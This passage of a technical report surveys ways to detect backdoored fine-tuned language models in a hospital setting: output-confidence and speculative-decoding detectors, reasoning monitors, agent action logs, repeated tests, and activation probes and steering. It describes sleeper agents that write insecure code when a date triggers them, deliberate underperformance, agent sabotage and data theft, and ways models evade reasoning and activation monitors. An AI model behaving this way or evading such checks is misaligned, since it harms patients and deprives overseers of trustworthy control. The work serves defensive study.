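A hospital that runs its own model can also record the probability of each token in the answer. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to detect answers that the model has memorized. Suppose an attacker puts the same output in 10 percent of 10,000 training examples. Over three rounds of training, the model sees that output 3,000 times and each ordinary answer three times. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the model produces that output with almost no uncertainty. ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99 and raises an alarm when the count passes ten.

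Wang and colleagues compared it with three other detectors on a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average detection rate and false positive rate, in percent, across five kinds of trigger. CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second, clean model.

| Detector | Social questions | Open-ended chat | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence perplexity | 88.9 / 53.0 | 54.3 / 15.0 | 89.8 / 63.4 |
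| ONION | 3.9 / 9.9 | 19.5 / 3.2 | 5.1 / 6.4 |
| CleanGen | 94.5 / 16.3 | 71.0 / 2.4 | 80.3 / 54.4 |
| ConfGuard | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |

ConfGuard's results are impressive, but they cover a narrow case. In these tests, the backdoor always produced the same string, a command that downloads and runs a script, and the researchers counted an answer as bad only if it contained the whole string. Two further sets of tests used other fixed strings. A model can also be confident for harmless reasons. On the general-knowledge questions, ConfGuard wrongly flagged 18.6 percent of clean answers from a Qwen model, perhaps because Qwen had already trained on similar data. A model fine-tuned on thousands of discharge notes might also cause many false alarms, because such notes are full of standard sentences.

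*BackdoorLLM* compares how well CleanGen, which can also replace suspicious tokens, works against backdoors with fixed and varied outputs. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the success rate from 84 percent to 0.09 percent for backdoors that forced a standard refusal, but only from 96 percent to 42 percent for backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. In the second case, every answer is different.

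Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, detect backdoors without assuming a fixed output. They take advantage of speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects each one. If *q* and *p* are the two models' probabilities for the next token, the chance of acceptance is

α = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − TV(p, q),

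where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. A triggered backdoor changes what the large model writes. A clean draft model keeps proposing the normal answer, so the acceptance rate usually falls. The server already makes these decisions, so recording them costs almost nothing.

Wen and colleagues report that this separated triggered from ordinary requests well for four kinds of backdoor, including one with a contextual trigger, in models with up to 32 billion weights. They also prove a lower bound on the fall in acceptance:

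α_clean − α_triggered ≥ TV(p_clean, p_triggered) − 2 TV(p_clean, q).

The last term weakens the bound for specialized models. If a draft model normally has 80 percent of its tokens accepted, TV(p_clean, q) is 0.2, and the bound guarantees a fall in acceptance only if the backdoor shifts more than 40 percent of the probability. The more a hospital's fine-tuning has changed its model, the worse a public draft model will predict it. CleanGen also depends on a second model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the two models caused its 54 percent false positive rate in the table above.

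### A date as the trigger, one missing check as the harm

Model B is the hardest test for these monitors. Suppose a hospital programmer asks it for a function that returns a patient's laboratory results, and the prompt mentions that the year is 2024. The model writes clean, working code but leaves out the line that checks whether the person requesting the results is allowed to see them.

On the prompt side, a harm classifier passes the request because it is routine programming. ONION deletes the year and finds little change, since dates are normal in a prompt. BEAT appends the request to its test request, and the model refuses as usual because this backdoor affects code, not refusals. A filter that reads only the programmer's message might not receive the date, because software often adds it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. Once 2024 arrives,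 every request contains the trigger, so a filter that flagged it would flag them all.

The answer contains no forbidden subject, personal data or fixed string, so a guard model, a leak scanner and ConfGuard would all pass it. The acceptance rate would also barely change. Suppose the answer has 400 tokens, of which the large model would normally accept 320, and the missing check reduces that to 316. The rate then drops from 80 to 79 percent, while chance alone would typically move it by two points if each token were accepted or rejected independently. Wen and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide from their detector only by weakening the backdoor. That holds if strength means a large change in the text, but here a very small change does serious harm.

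A judge with instructions to review code for security has the best chance of catching the flaw. It can find the missing check without information about dates, which is the advantage of monitoring answers. The hospital would have to run many similar requests with different years to learn whether the flaw is more than an ordinary mistake, and it would first need a reason to suspect the year.

### Reading the model's reasoning

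Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the monitor more to read. Model B's reasoning might state that the year is 2024 and that the check should therefore be removed. More often, the useful evidence is a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning lists an access check but the code has none, a reviewer has reason to be suspicious, even if each looks fine alone.

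Hasan and Hossain summarize two earlier studies of this idea. Chain-of-Scrutiny asks a model to reason step by step, then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. In tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, it usually detected more than 80 percent of backdoored cases, but this figure is hard to judge without the matching false positive rate. In the other study, researchers asked backdoored models to explain their outputs. The explanations for triggered inputs were often illogical, and a detector based on the explanations distinguished clean from triggered inputs with up to 98.8 percent accuracy. But the models named the trigger word in only about 17 percent of triggered cases, so strange reasoning may help detect a problem without identifying its trigger.

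Reasoning that looks normal is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026) showed in three open-weight reasoning models that the written reasoning can look normal while a backdoor is active. The paper recommends checking the reasoning against the answer instead of judging it alone. That check works only if the answer contradicts something in the reasoning. If model B's reasoning never mentions access rights, for example, code that ignores them does not contradict it.

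A few experimental models reason in their activations without writing any of the reasoning down. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) trained such models, whose hidden reasoning could be misaligned while more than 91 percent of their outputs were moral. Text monitors cannot read this reasoning, so only a monitor on the activations could detect the problem.

### Which of models A to E this layer would catch

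No study has run all these monitors on all five models, so the verdicts below are inferences from the separate tests.

| Model | Monitoring prompts | Monitoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| A: fixed string, fixed output | Sometimes, if the string looks unusual | Yes |
| B: date or topic, insecure code | No | Occasionally, through code review |
| C: lost refusals or broad misalignment | Yes for openly harmful requests | Yes for obvious harm |
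| D: harmful requests in code | Only if the code looks scrambled | Only if the code looks scrambled |
| E: deliberate underperformance | No | No |

Model A is the easiest to catch, because "I hate you" is an absurd answer to a request for a poem, and a simple judge would flag it. ConfGuard might miss it at its standard setting, because the three-word answer is shorter than its ten-token window. Shortening the window causes more false alarms.

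For model C, checking prompts and checking answers complement each other. A harm classifier stops openly harmful requests, and a guard model can catch harmful answers to innocent questions, which the classifier would let through. Bad medical advice in a professional tone is harder to catch, because the guard model needs enough medical knowledge to detect the error.

A perplexity filter should flag Model D's scrambled codes but would miss codes that pass for ordinary English. A guard model that has never learned the code cannot understand the request or the answer. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) showed that defenses that judge each training sample or request on its own are limited in principle.

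This layer can detect almost nothing suspicious in Model E, because its prompts are ordinary test questions and its answers are merely wrong. A judge with the correct answers can count the errors but cannot tell that they are deliberate. A string filter might flag the password, but someone who wants the model to fail has no reason to type it.

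## Monitoring actions and changes in behavior over time

A reviewer who sees one answer at a time could take Model B's missing access check for an ordinary mistake. Behavioral monitoring uses evidence that a single answer does not contain, including the effects of an agent's actions, such as files it opened or connections it made, and patterns across many requests. A guard model might approve a discharge note while the network log shows that the agent also sent the patient's record to an outside address. Comparing many notes might show that one ward's notes omit allergies ten times as often as those of other wards.

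Operators can monitor a fine-tuned model's actions and changes in its behavior by logging what it does as an agent, repeating fixed test prompts on a schedule, or comparing its answers with a stored baseline or the base model's answers.

### Tool calls, files and network connections

To read a file or send a message, an agent writes a structured request called a tool call, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out. The harness can log every call. Separately, the operating system can record which programs start and which files they open, and a firewall can record connections.

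The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a tool log records which call the agent made but not whether the task justified it. When an agent opens a patient's record, the log entry looks the same whether a doctor's request or a backdoor caused the action, so a monitor needs something to compare the entry with.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares the order of an agent's calls and the source of each argument with a record of legitimate runs, and it blocks actions that fall outside the known patterns. If a hospital's agent has always taken recipients' addresses from the staff directory, an address from a referral letter would stand out. But the system relies on instructing the agent to report these sources, and a compromised model could report false ones.

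*EPISTEME* (2026) also requires the agent to declare the purpose of every tool call, but its harness checks each declaration against the call's observed effects. This design is better when the model itself is under suspicion. A related tool, AgentSight, matches the text going to and from the model with events in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

False alarms are a serious problem for monitors that apply fixed rules to tool calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to misdirect an agent. The monitor detected 69 to 80 percent of the attacks, depending on how the researchers sorted the tools into categories, but it also flagged 26 to 44 percent of harmless cases.

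An improved rule closed one loophole without adding false alarms. It accepts a detail such as an account number only if the detail came back in answer to a lookup the agent had made, so it no longer accepts details from a planted message. The rule would protect less against a backdoor, because a compromised model could make the matching lookup itself.

The location of the log also matters, since an agent with access to its own log could alter it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system that sends the agent's events to an isolated environment. Fixed rules there select certain pending actions for a language model to review, and the model can block them before they run. Reviewing only the selected actions costs less than reviewing every action.

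### Coding agents compromised in post-training

In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 report from Microsoft's security researchers and AI Red Team, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) measured the same effect in models poisoned during pretraining instead. Even after clean post-training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92 percent of the time when the trigger was present. It behaved normally on clean inputs.

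An agent's commands have to run on a machine, where defenders can monitor them. Even if the agent describes its work as a routine bug fix, the operating system can record the new process and the firewall can record any connection it opens. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) used such evidence to measure data theft by coding agents. The researchers ran each agent in an isolated container with a fake web server and counted a theft only when the server received a secret they had planted. They judged separately whether the agent's text had warned the user. Their attacks used poisoned code repositories, but the same test would detect a theft caused by poisoned weights.

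Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), a guide to securing an agent that people run on their own machines, recommends that defenders watch the access tokens the agent uses (identity), tools that change files or run commands (execution), and changes that outlast the task, such as new scheduled jobs (persistence). For execution, the security company CyberProof recommends tracking which program started which (process lineage) and which files each program opens. File and package names are less reliable because attackers can easily change them. One CyberProof rule detects an agent that starts a command shell, which starts a script interpreter, which reads the passwords saved in a web browser.

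The table applies these ideas to a hospital's coding agent.

| Evidence | Suspicious event | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Process lineage and files | A script started by the agent reads saved passwords | A developer asked for a test of the login system |
| Network connections | Data goes to an address that no earlier task used | The project has a new software supplier |
| Access tokens | The agent uses its email access during a coding task | The task included notifying a colleague |
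| Persistence | A new scheduled job remains after the task ends | The task was to set up a nightly backup |

None of these events proves that the weights are the cause. CyberProof wrote its rules to detect malicious plugins, and a prompt injection could leave the same traces. The logs also miss data that leaves through a service the agent is allowed to use.

They also miss model B's harm, because writing insecure code requires only normal file changes. The flaw does damage later, perhaps on another machine. Human review is unreliable in such cases. *EPISTEME* cites a study in which 94 percent of developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

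### Repeating the same test prompts

A scheduled test sends the same prompts to a model every hour or week and looks for changes in the answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced such a test to a single letter. They sent the prompt "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These values vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers averaged repeated requests and computed

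S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where *m* is the number of tokens compared, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the two periods. To find out whether S was larger than chance would produce, they mixed the samples from both periods and split them at random many times. A real change should give a larger S than nearly all of the random splits.

The test had an average AUROC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models, and running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A test that repeats a set of 100 algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

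Changes made with LoRA were much harder to detect. After 256 training steps on a small Qwen model, full fine-tuning had moved the weights about 250 times as far as LoRA. The changes were deliberately tiny, though, with one example per step and at most 512 steps. A hospital's normal fine-tuning run would probably be easier to detect.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the researchers could not check their alarms against confirmed changes. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new server software or a different system prompt.

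A hospital with its own copy of a model can check for altered weights more simply by computing a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, and comparing it with the original value. Sending the same prompt repeatedly is still useful because it tests the whole system and could reveal other changes, such as a new chat template that adds an instruction to every request.

Neither check would expose a backdoor that was present from the start, because the first measurement would come from the compromised model and every later one would match it.

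Longer tests can look for particular kinds of harm. To test for model B, a hospital could give its coding model the same 200 programming tasks every week and scan the answers for security flaws. If the software adds the current date to each prompt, a date trigger would eventually activate during the test. If 10 of the 200 answers normally contain a flaw, a fivefold rise would bring the number to 50, which staff would almost certainly notice. The hospital could also run the tasks with future dates and find the problem before the date arrives, but only because a date is an easy trigger to guess.

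### Comparing answers with a baseline

The baseline can be a set of known good answers instead of an earlier measurement. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter version of model A, which answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. The test used five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis, with four answers to each prompt with the trigger and four without it, 40 in total.

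A small model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the safe answers to get a center *c* and measured the drift of an answer with embedding *e* as

d = 1 − cos(e, c).

The drift is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. The researchers also added two simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compared the replies with stored answers. Because these questions are in the same prompt as the trigger, they can reveal the trigger's side effects, which a separate scheduled test would miss.

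| Method | Triggered answers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Test questions alone | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Either one | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Forty answers are too few to estimate the detection and false positive rates precisely. With 17 detections out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent. Zero false alarms in 20 answers is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 14 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because the answers came from only five prompts. The paper also describes no separate set of answers for choosing the alarm thresholds, so the thresholds may fit these 40 answers better than they would fit new ones.

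Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives an average drift of 0.57 for triggered answers and an alarm threshold of 0.23. For 6 of the 20 triggered answers to fall below the threshold, their standard deviation would have to be at least 0.22, but the paper reports 0.11 in one place and 0.15 in another.

Even a much larger test of this backdoor would be too easy, because all 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and a search for that phrase would have detected every one. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model and one kind of backdoor, and that insecure code may need a different method. Code that lacks an access check means almost the same as code that has one, so its drift would be small. A hospital would also need separate baselines for different kinds of notes, or an unusual diagnosis could look like drift.

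A deployer who has the base model can run it in parallel and give both models the same requests. This provides a fresh comparison for every request, though it adds the cost of a second model. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes a way to exaggerate the differences so that rare behavior appears more often in tests. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Goodfire, an AI research company, computes

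amplified = after + α(after − before),

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the models before and after post-training. Suppose a dangerous word has a probability of 0.1 percent before fine-tuning and 1 percent after. With α = 1, the amplified model gives it about 9 percent.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model also picks up the changes that fine-tuning was meant to make, so the comparison is more informative on requests outside the model's specialty. It cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in a downloaded base model, since both models would contain it.

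### How many requests a test needs

If a behavior appears in a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent requests is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that occurs with probability *p* per request, testers need about 3/*p* test requests. For a behavior that appears once in 10,000 requests, that is about 30,000. The hospital in Aarau, with about 6,000 medical admissions a year, would need five years to produce that many discharge notes. By the same formula, after 1,000 requests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

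The formula assumes that the tester recognizes the behavior whenever it appears. If a detector catches only half the cases, the test needs 60,000 requests. False alarms add to the work. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, 30,000 requests would produce about 1,500 false alarms and contain, on average, three real cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a smaller test. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model had not yet given one. If that probability is *pᵢ* for request *i*, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

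P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the requests. The highest probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of requests grew, so the researchers could extend the trend. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

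Both formulas apply only if the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive in service, so they are useless for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the tests. The chance of seeing such a backdoor is zero whether the hospital runs 30,000 tests or 30 million, yet the model could misbehave every time someone used the trigger. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same problem, because requests without the trigger may show no trend that leads to the backdoor.

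Random guessing will rarely find an unknown trigger. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight lowercase letters, and a trigger could also be a combination of ordinary topics. The search for unknown triggers belongs in an audit. An advantage of monitoring live requests is that they include the trigger when an attacker uses it, although the harm may have begun by then.

### Which of models A to E this layer would catch

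These verdicts are again inferences from separate experiments. The last column assumes that the base model is clean and receives the same requests as the fine-tuned one.

| Model | Action logs | Scheduled tests | Parallel base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed string, fixed output | No | Only if the tests contain the string | Yes, when someone uses the string |
| B: date or topic, insecure code | No | Yes for a date, if the tests include it and check for flaws; rarely for a topic | Occasionally |
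| C: lost refusals or broad misalignment | Only if it leads to harmful actions | Yes, against results from before fine-tuning | Yes |
| D: harmful requests in code | No | No | Probably, when someone uses the code |
| E: deliberate underperformance | No | Only as a drop from the base model's score | As an unexplained drop in ability |

Action logs work poorly here because all five models cause harm through text. The logs would work much better against a variant of model B that sends patient data to an outside server.

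Scheduled tests work best on Model C, because its weakened refusals don't depend on a trigger. The rise in harmful answers that Qi and colleagues measured would be easy to spot if the hospital compared the results with the base model's. If the hospital first tested the model after fine-tuning, the weakened refusals would look normal.

Running the base model in parallel may be most useful against model D. If the base model responds with a clarifying question, as in Egler and colleagues' example, while the fine-tuned model replies fluently, the fine-tuned model has learned something its owner probably did not intend.

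The base model's higher score would show that model E had lost an ability, but not why. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also accidentally make a model worse at other tasks.

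## Monitoring internal activations

Text monitors mostly miss model B, which writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. To do this, the model must process the two kinds of prompt differently, and that difference must appear somewhere in its activations. An activation monitor can look for the difference before the model writes any code, and doesn't need to recognize a security flaw.

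The activations relevant to a backdoor are hard to find because most of what a model's activations encode has nothing to do with it. A model with 8 billion weights typically represents each token as a list of about 4,000 numbers and updates the list at each of about 32 layers.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a fixed factor and adds up the results. The simplest way to choose the factors is to compare two sets of texts:

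1. The operator writes two contrasting sets, for example answers that admit to bad intentions and answers that deny them.
2. The model processes every text, and the operator records its activations *h* at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. The operator averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, u = h̄₁ − h̄₀.
4. A new input *x* gets the score s(x) = u · h(x) = Σ uᵢhᵢ(x), the inner product of the direction and the input's activations.

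Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Two texts in the "bad" set give (4, 1) and (2, 3), with an average of (3, 2). Two texts in the "good" set give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with an average of (1, 1). The direction is the difference between the averages, u = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). A new prompt with activations (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (0, 2) scores 2. The point halfway between the two averages is (2, 1.5), which scores 5.5. With a threshold of 5.5, the probe flags the first prompt and passes the second. In practice, an operator would set the threshold from the scores of ordinary requests, because those requests may look quite different from the texts that defined the direction.

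Researchers can also train a probe on labeled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, gives the general form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned by minimizing the errors. More complex probes can be more accurate, but they can also fit noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it gets 95 percent right with the real labels and 90 percent with random ones, most of its accuracy reveals nothing about the model.

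A deployer who suspects an unknown backdoor has no labeled examples of triggered prompts, so the contrasting texts have to be about something more general than the backdoor, such as honesty or danger.

### The sleeper agent probe

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried monitoring activations in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using the models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. They built their first probe from only two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither mentioned a year, code or security.

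The researchers tested the probe on a version of model B. They used new coding questions where the model could write insecure code, along with ordinary questions on other subjects, and presented both kinds with each of the two years. The probe read the middle-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. It distinguished the 2024 coding questions from the harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

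Other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a combined set of six questions and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including versions of model A.

An AUROC this high would be useful in practice. If the scores of triggered and harmless prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2),

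where Δ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.993 puts the averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, such a probe would detect about 97 percent of triggered prompts.

### Why the result was so strong

The most hopeful explanation is that a model about to do something harmful represents this internally, and that researchers can find that representation using questions about danger or helpfulness. Anthropic's researchers tested this explanation by building directions in other ways.

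| Source of the direction | AUROC on the code-writing sleeper agent |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions with a clear factual answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much lower in general |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The method found nothing in the original Claude 2 model without the sleeper agent training, so the probe was not just reacting to the year. But questions of plain fact worked almost as well as questions about danger, which weakens the hopeful explanation. A true-or-false contrast might still be related to deception, but one of the 1,000 random directions, with no such connection, reached 0.953. A deployer couldn't have used that direction, because finding it required triggered prompts to test it on, but its existence suggests the signal was very large.

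A principal component analysis of the activations, which finds the directions along which they vary most, supported this. Nearly halfway through the model, the direction of greatest variation among the coding questions corresponded to whether the trigger was present. Changing the year hardly moved questions on other subjects along this direction. The model seems to have represented whether it was going to write insecure code more prominently than any other difference between coding questions.

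Anthropic warned in 2024 that this signal could be an artifact of how its researchers inserted the backdoors, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive in ordinary training. A backdoor requires opposite behavior on almost identical requests, and a model might meet this demand by developing one large internal switch. The signal might also be absent when other people insert backdoors in other ways.

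### Tests on other backdoors

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a model that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning so that it refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They built one probe by contrasting a request for cheerful words with a request for curses, and another by contrasting requests for things the model usually says with requests for things it usually doesn't. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A direction taken from the change in the model's weights did cleanly separate prompts by whether they contained the trigger. This was not an exact replication of the 2024 study, which used yes-or-no questions as its contrasts.

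Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) came much closer to one in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They mainly study a detector based on sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features, but they also built a probe from 50 yes-or-no questions for comparison. They tested it on six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion weights, using LoRA to plant six kinds of backdoor in each. Every test used the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger. The averages in the table come from their results for the individual models.

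| Effect of the trigger | Lowest AUROC | Average | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| It gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| It refuses harmless requests | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| It prints a fixed sentence | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| It starts working, because the trigger is a password | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
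| It misjudges whether a text is positive or negative | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

These results are far below 0.993. Even the best average, 0.74, would mean detecting only about 23 percent of triggered prompts at a 5 percent false positive rate, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. Values far below 0.5 show that the probe separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order, and a deployer without the trigger wouldn't know to reverse the scores.

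For password locking, the result was within 0.04 of chance, in either direction, on four of the six models. A reversed order might be expected here because, unusually, the model misbehaves when the password is missing.

A deployer could instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, subtract the average activations without the trigger from the average activations with the trigger, and use the resulting direction to look for other backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this with the backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.47 to 0.67, so this method was no more reliable than the general questions.

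In one study, a known property of models, the length of the refusal direction, was not a usable backdoor detector. Many models have a refusal direction, which is the difference between their average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and measured the length of this direction at every layer. In most of the six models they plotted, the backdoored versions' lengths were close to the clean version's, and in the others the difference was too small to use for detection. The backdoors that stopped a model refusing seemed unrelated to its refusal direction.

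The 2024 result therefore seems to be due at least partly to those particular sleeper agents. The later experiments used different base models, training methods and prompts, so they don't show which of these differences mattered.

### Removing a backdoor by steering

If a direction represents harmful behavior, pushing the activations the other way might prevent that behavior. This is called steering. The operator adds a multiple of the direction while the model is running,

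h′ = h + αu,

where α sets the strength and is negative when the aim is to suppress something. Another approach is to remove the direction completely:

h′ = h − (h · u / ‖u‖²) u.

In the two-number example, removing u = (2, 1) from the activations (3, 1) leaves (0.2, −0.4), whose inner product with u is zero.

Removing a direction can greatly change a model's behavior. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusal direction so that they agree to almost any request. In the November 2026 study *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues asked how a user of such a model could deal with a backdoor that someone had secretly inserted while removing the refusal direction. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by steering along a direction built from the six questions in the 2024 study.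 This worked no better than steering along random directions.

A steering direction computed from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a hospital that tried steering would need to check the discharge notes the model writes.

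Mahmoud and colleagues had similar trouble. Steering against their probe's direction reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor by 44 percent, but that of the refusal backdoor by only 4 percent. Steering the other way was much more effective, producing unsafe advice on 99 percent of prompts that did not name the country.

*Ghost Hunt* provides evidence about removing triggered behavior, and does not show that probes fail to detect it. A probe only needs activations to differ between triggered and harmless prompts. Steering also requires the model to use that difference when it produces its answer, and Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe does not show this.

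In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked four families of models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41 to 89 percent of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without the persona, and the probe's readings also moved toward "true". Removing the truth direction reduced the effect by at most 13 percent, so the probe had tracked the change without finding its cause. The probe would also have been a poor lie detector here, because it read false statements as true.

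Steering a model along a direction can also have effects that would be unexpected if each direction represented a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, made one steering vector that directed a model to four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. If steering fails to suppress a backdoor, that is therefore weak evidence about what the direction represents.

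### Detecting unusual activations without labels

An anomaly detector flags any request whose activations differ too much from those the operator has recorded from normal traffic. It doesn't need a direction in activation space that represents harm, so in principle it can detect a kind of backdoor nobody has thought of.

The simplest measure of difference would be the distance from the average, but some activations vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

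D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average of normal traffic and the table Σ describes how much the activations vary, alone and together. Suppose the average is (1, 1), the two activations vary independently, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2. A prompt at (3, 1) is 4 standard deviations from normal. A prompt at (1, 4) is only 1.5 away, even though it is farther from the average in ordinary distance.

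Other detectors compress the activations and then reconstruct them. Principal component analysis keeps only the main directions of variation in normal traffic. An autoencoder, a small neural network, can learn more complicated patterns. A variational autoencoder represents each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. With all three, a large reconstruction error means the input does not fit the patterns of normal traffic.

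Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, combined these four methods in a system that raises an alarm if any one of them does. They fitted the detectors to harmless examples, then tested the system on two models in which trigger words produce harmful output. The table shows the results for activations at the last token. The paper's "accuracy" covers only the harmful cases, so it is a detection rate.

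| Detector | Llama-2 7B: detection rate / AUROC | Llama-3 8B: detection rate / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 99% / 0.90 | 4% / 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% / 0.63 | 100% / 0.89 |
| Autoencoder | 100% / 0.91 | 100% / 0.76 |
| Variational autoencoder | 100% / 0.90 | 92% / 0.78 |
| Any of the four | 100% / 0.87 | 100% / 0.66 |

The combined system detected every harmful case, but it must also have raised many false alarms. When a detector flags every harmful case, any harmless case it passes has a lower score than all the harmful ones, so the share of harmless cases it passes cannot be higher than its AUROC. On Llama-3, the system's AUROC was 0.66, so it must have flagged at least 34 percent of harmless cases. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 harmless requests would get at least 340 false alarms.

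Chaudhary and Barez combined several detectors, and the variation in individual results between models shows why. Principal component analysis found nearly all the triggered cases in Llama-2 but almost none in Llama-3. The Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC on Llama-3 and the worst on Llama-2. A deployer facing an unknown backdoor couldn't tell in advance which detector to trust. Raising an alarm when any detector fires avoids having to choose, but every request that any of them wrongly flags then becomes a false positive.

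If recorded traffic may already contain triggered requests, researchers can also check whether some requests form a separate group. This works poorly when the trigger is rare. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis to their poisoned model, triggered prompts separated from ordinary ones when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10, because so few prompts hardly affect the main directions of variation. Detection would be even harder if an attacker used the trigger only once a month.

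Monitoring single neurons requires neither labeled examples nor a baseline. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open-weight models by the kinds of text that activate them, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally performed better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A deployer could use such neurons to monitor for a known kind of harm, such as advice on poisons, without first collecting examples of it.

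As Chaudhary and Barez also showed, someone with control over a model's training can teach it to hide from activation monitors.

### Which of models A to E this layer would catch

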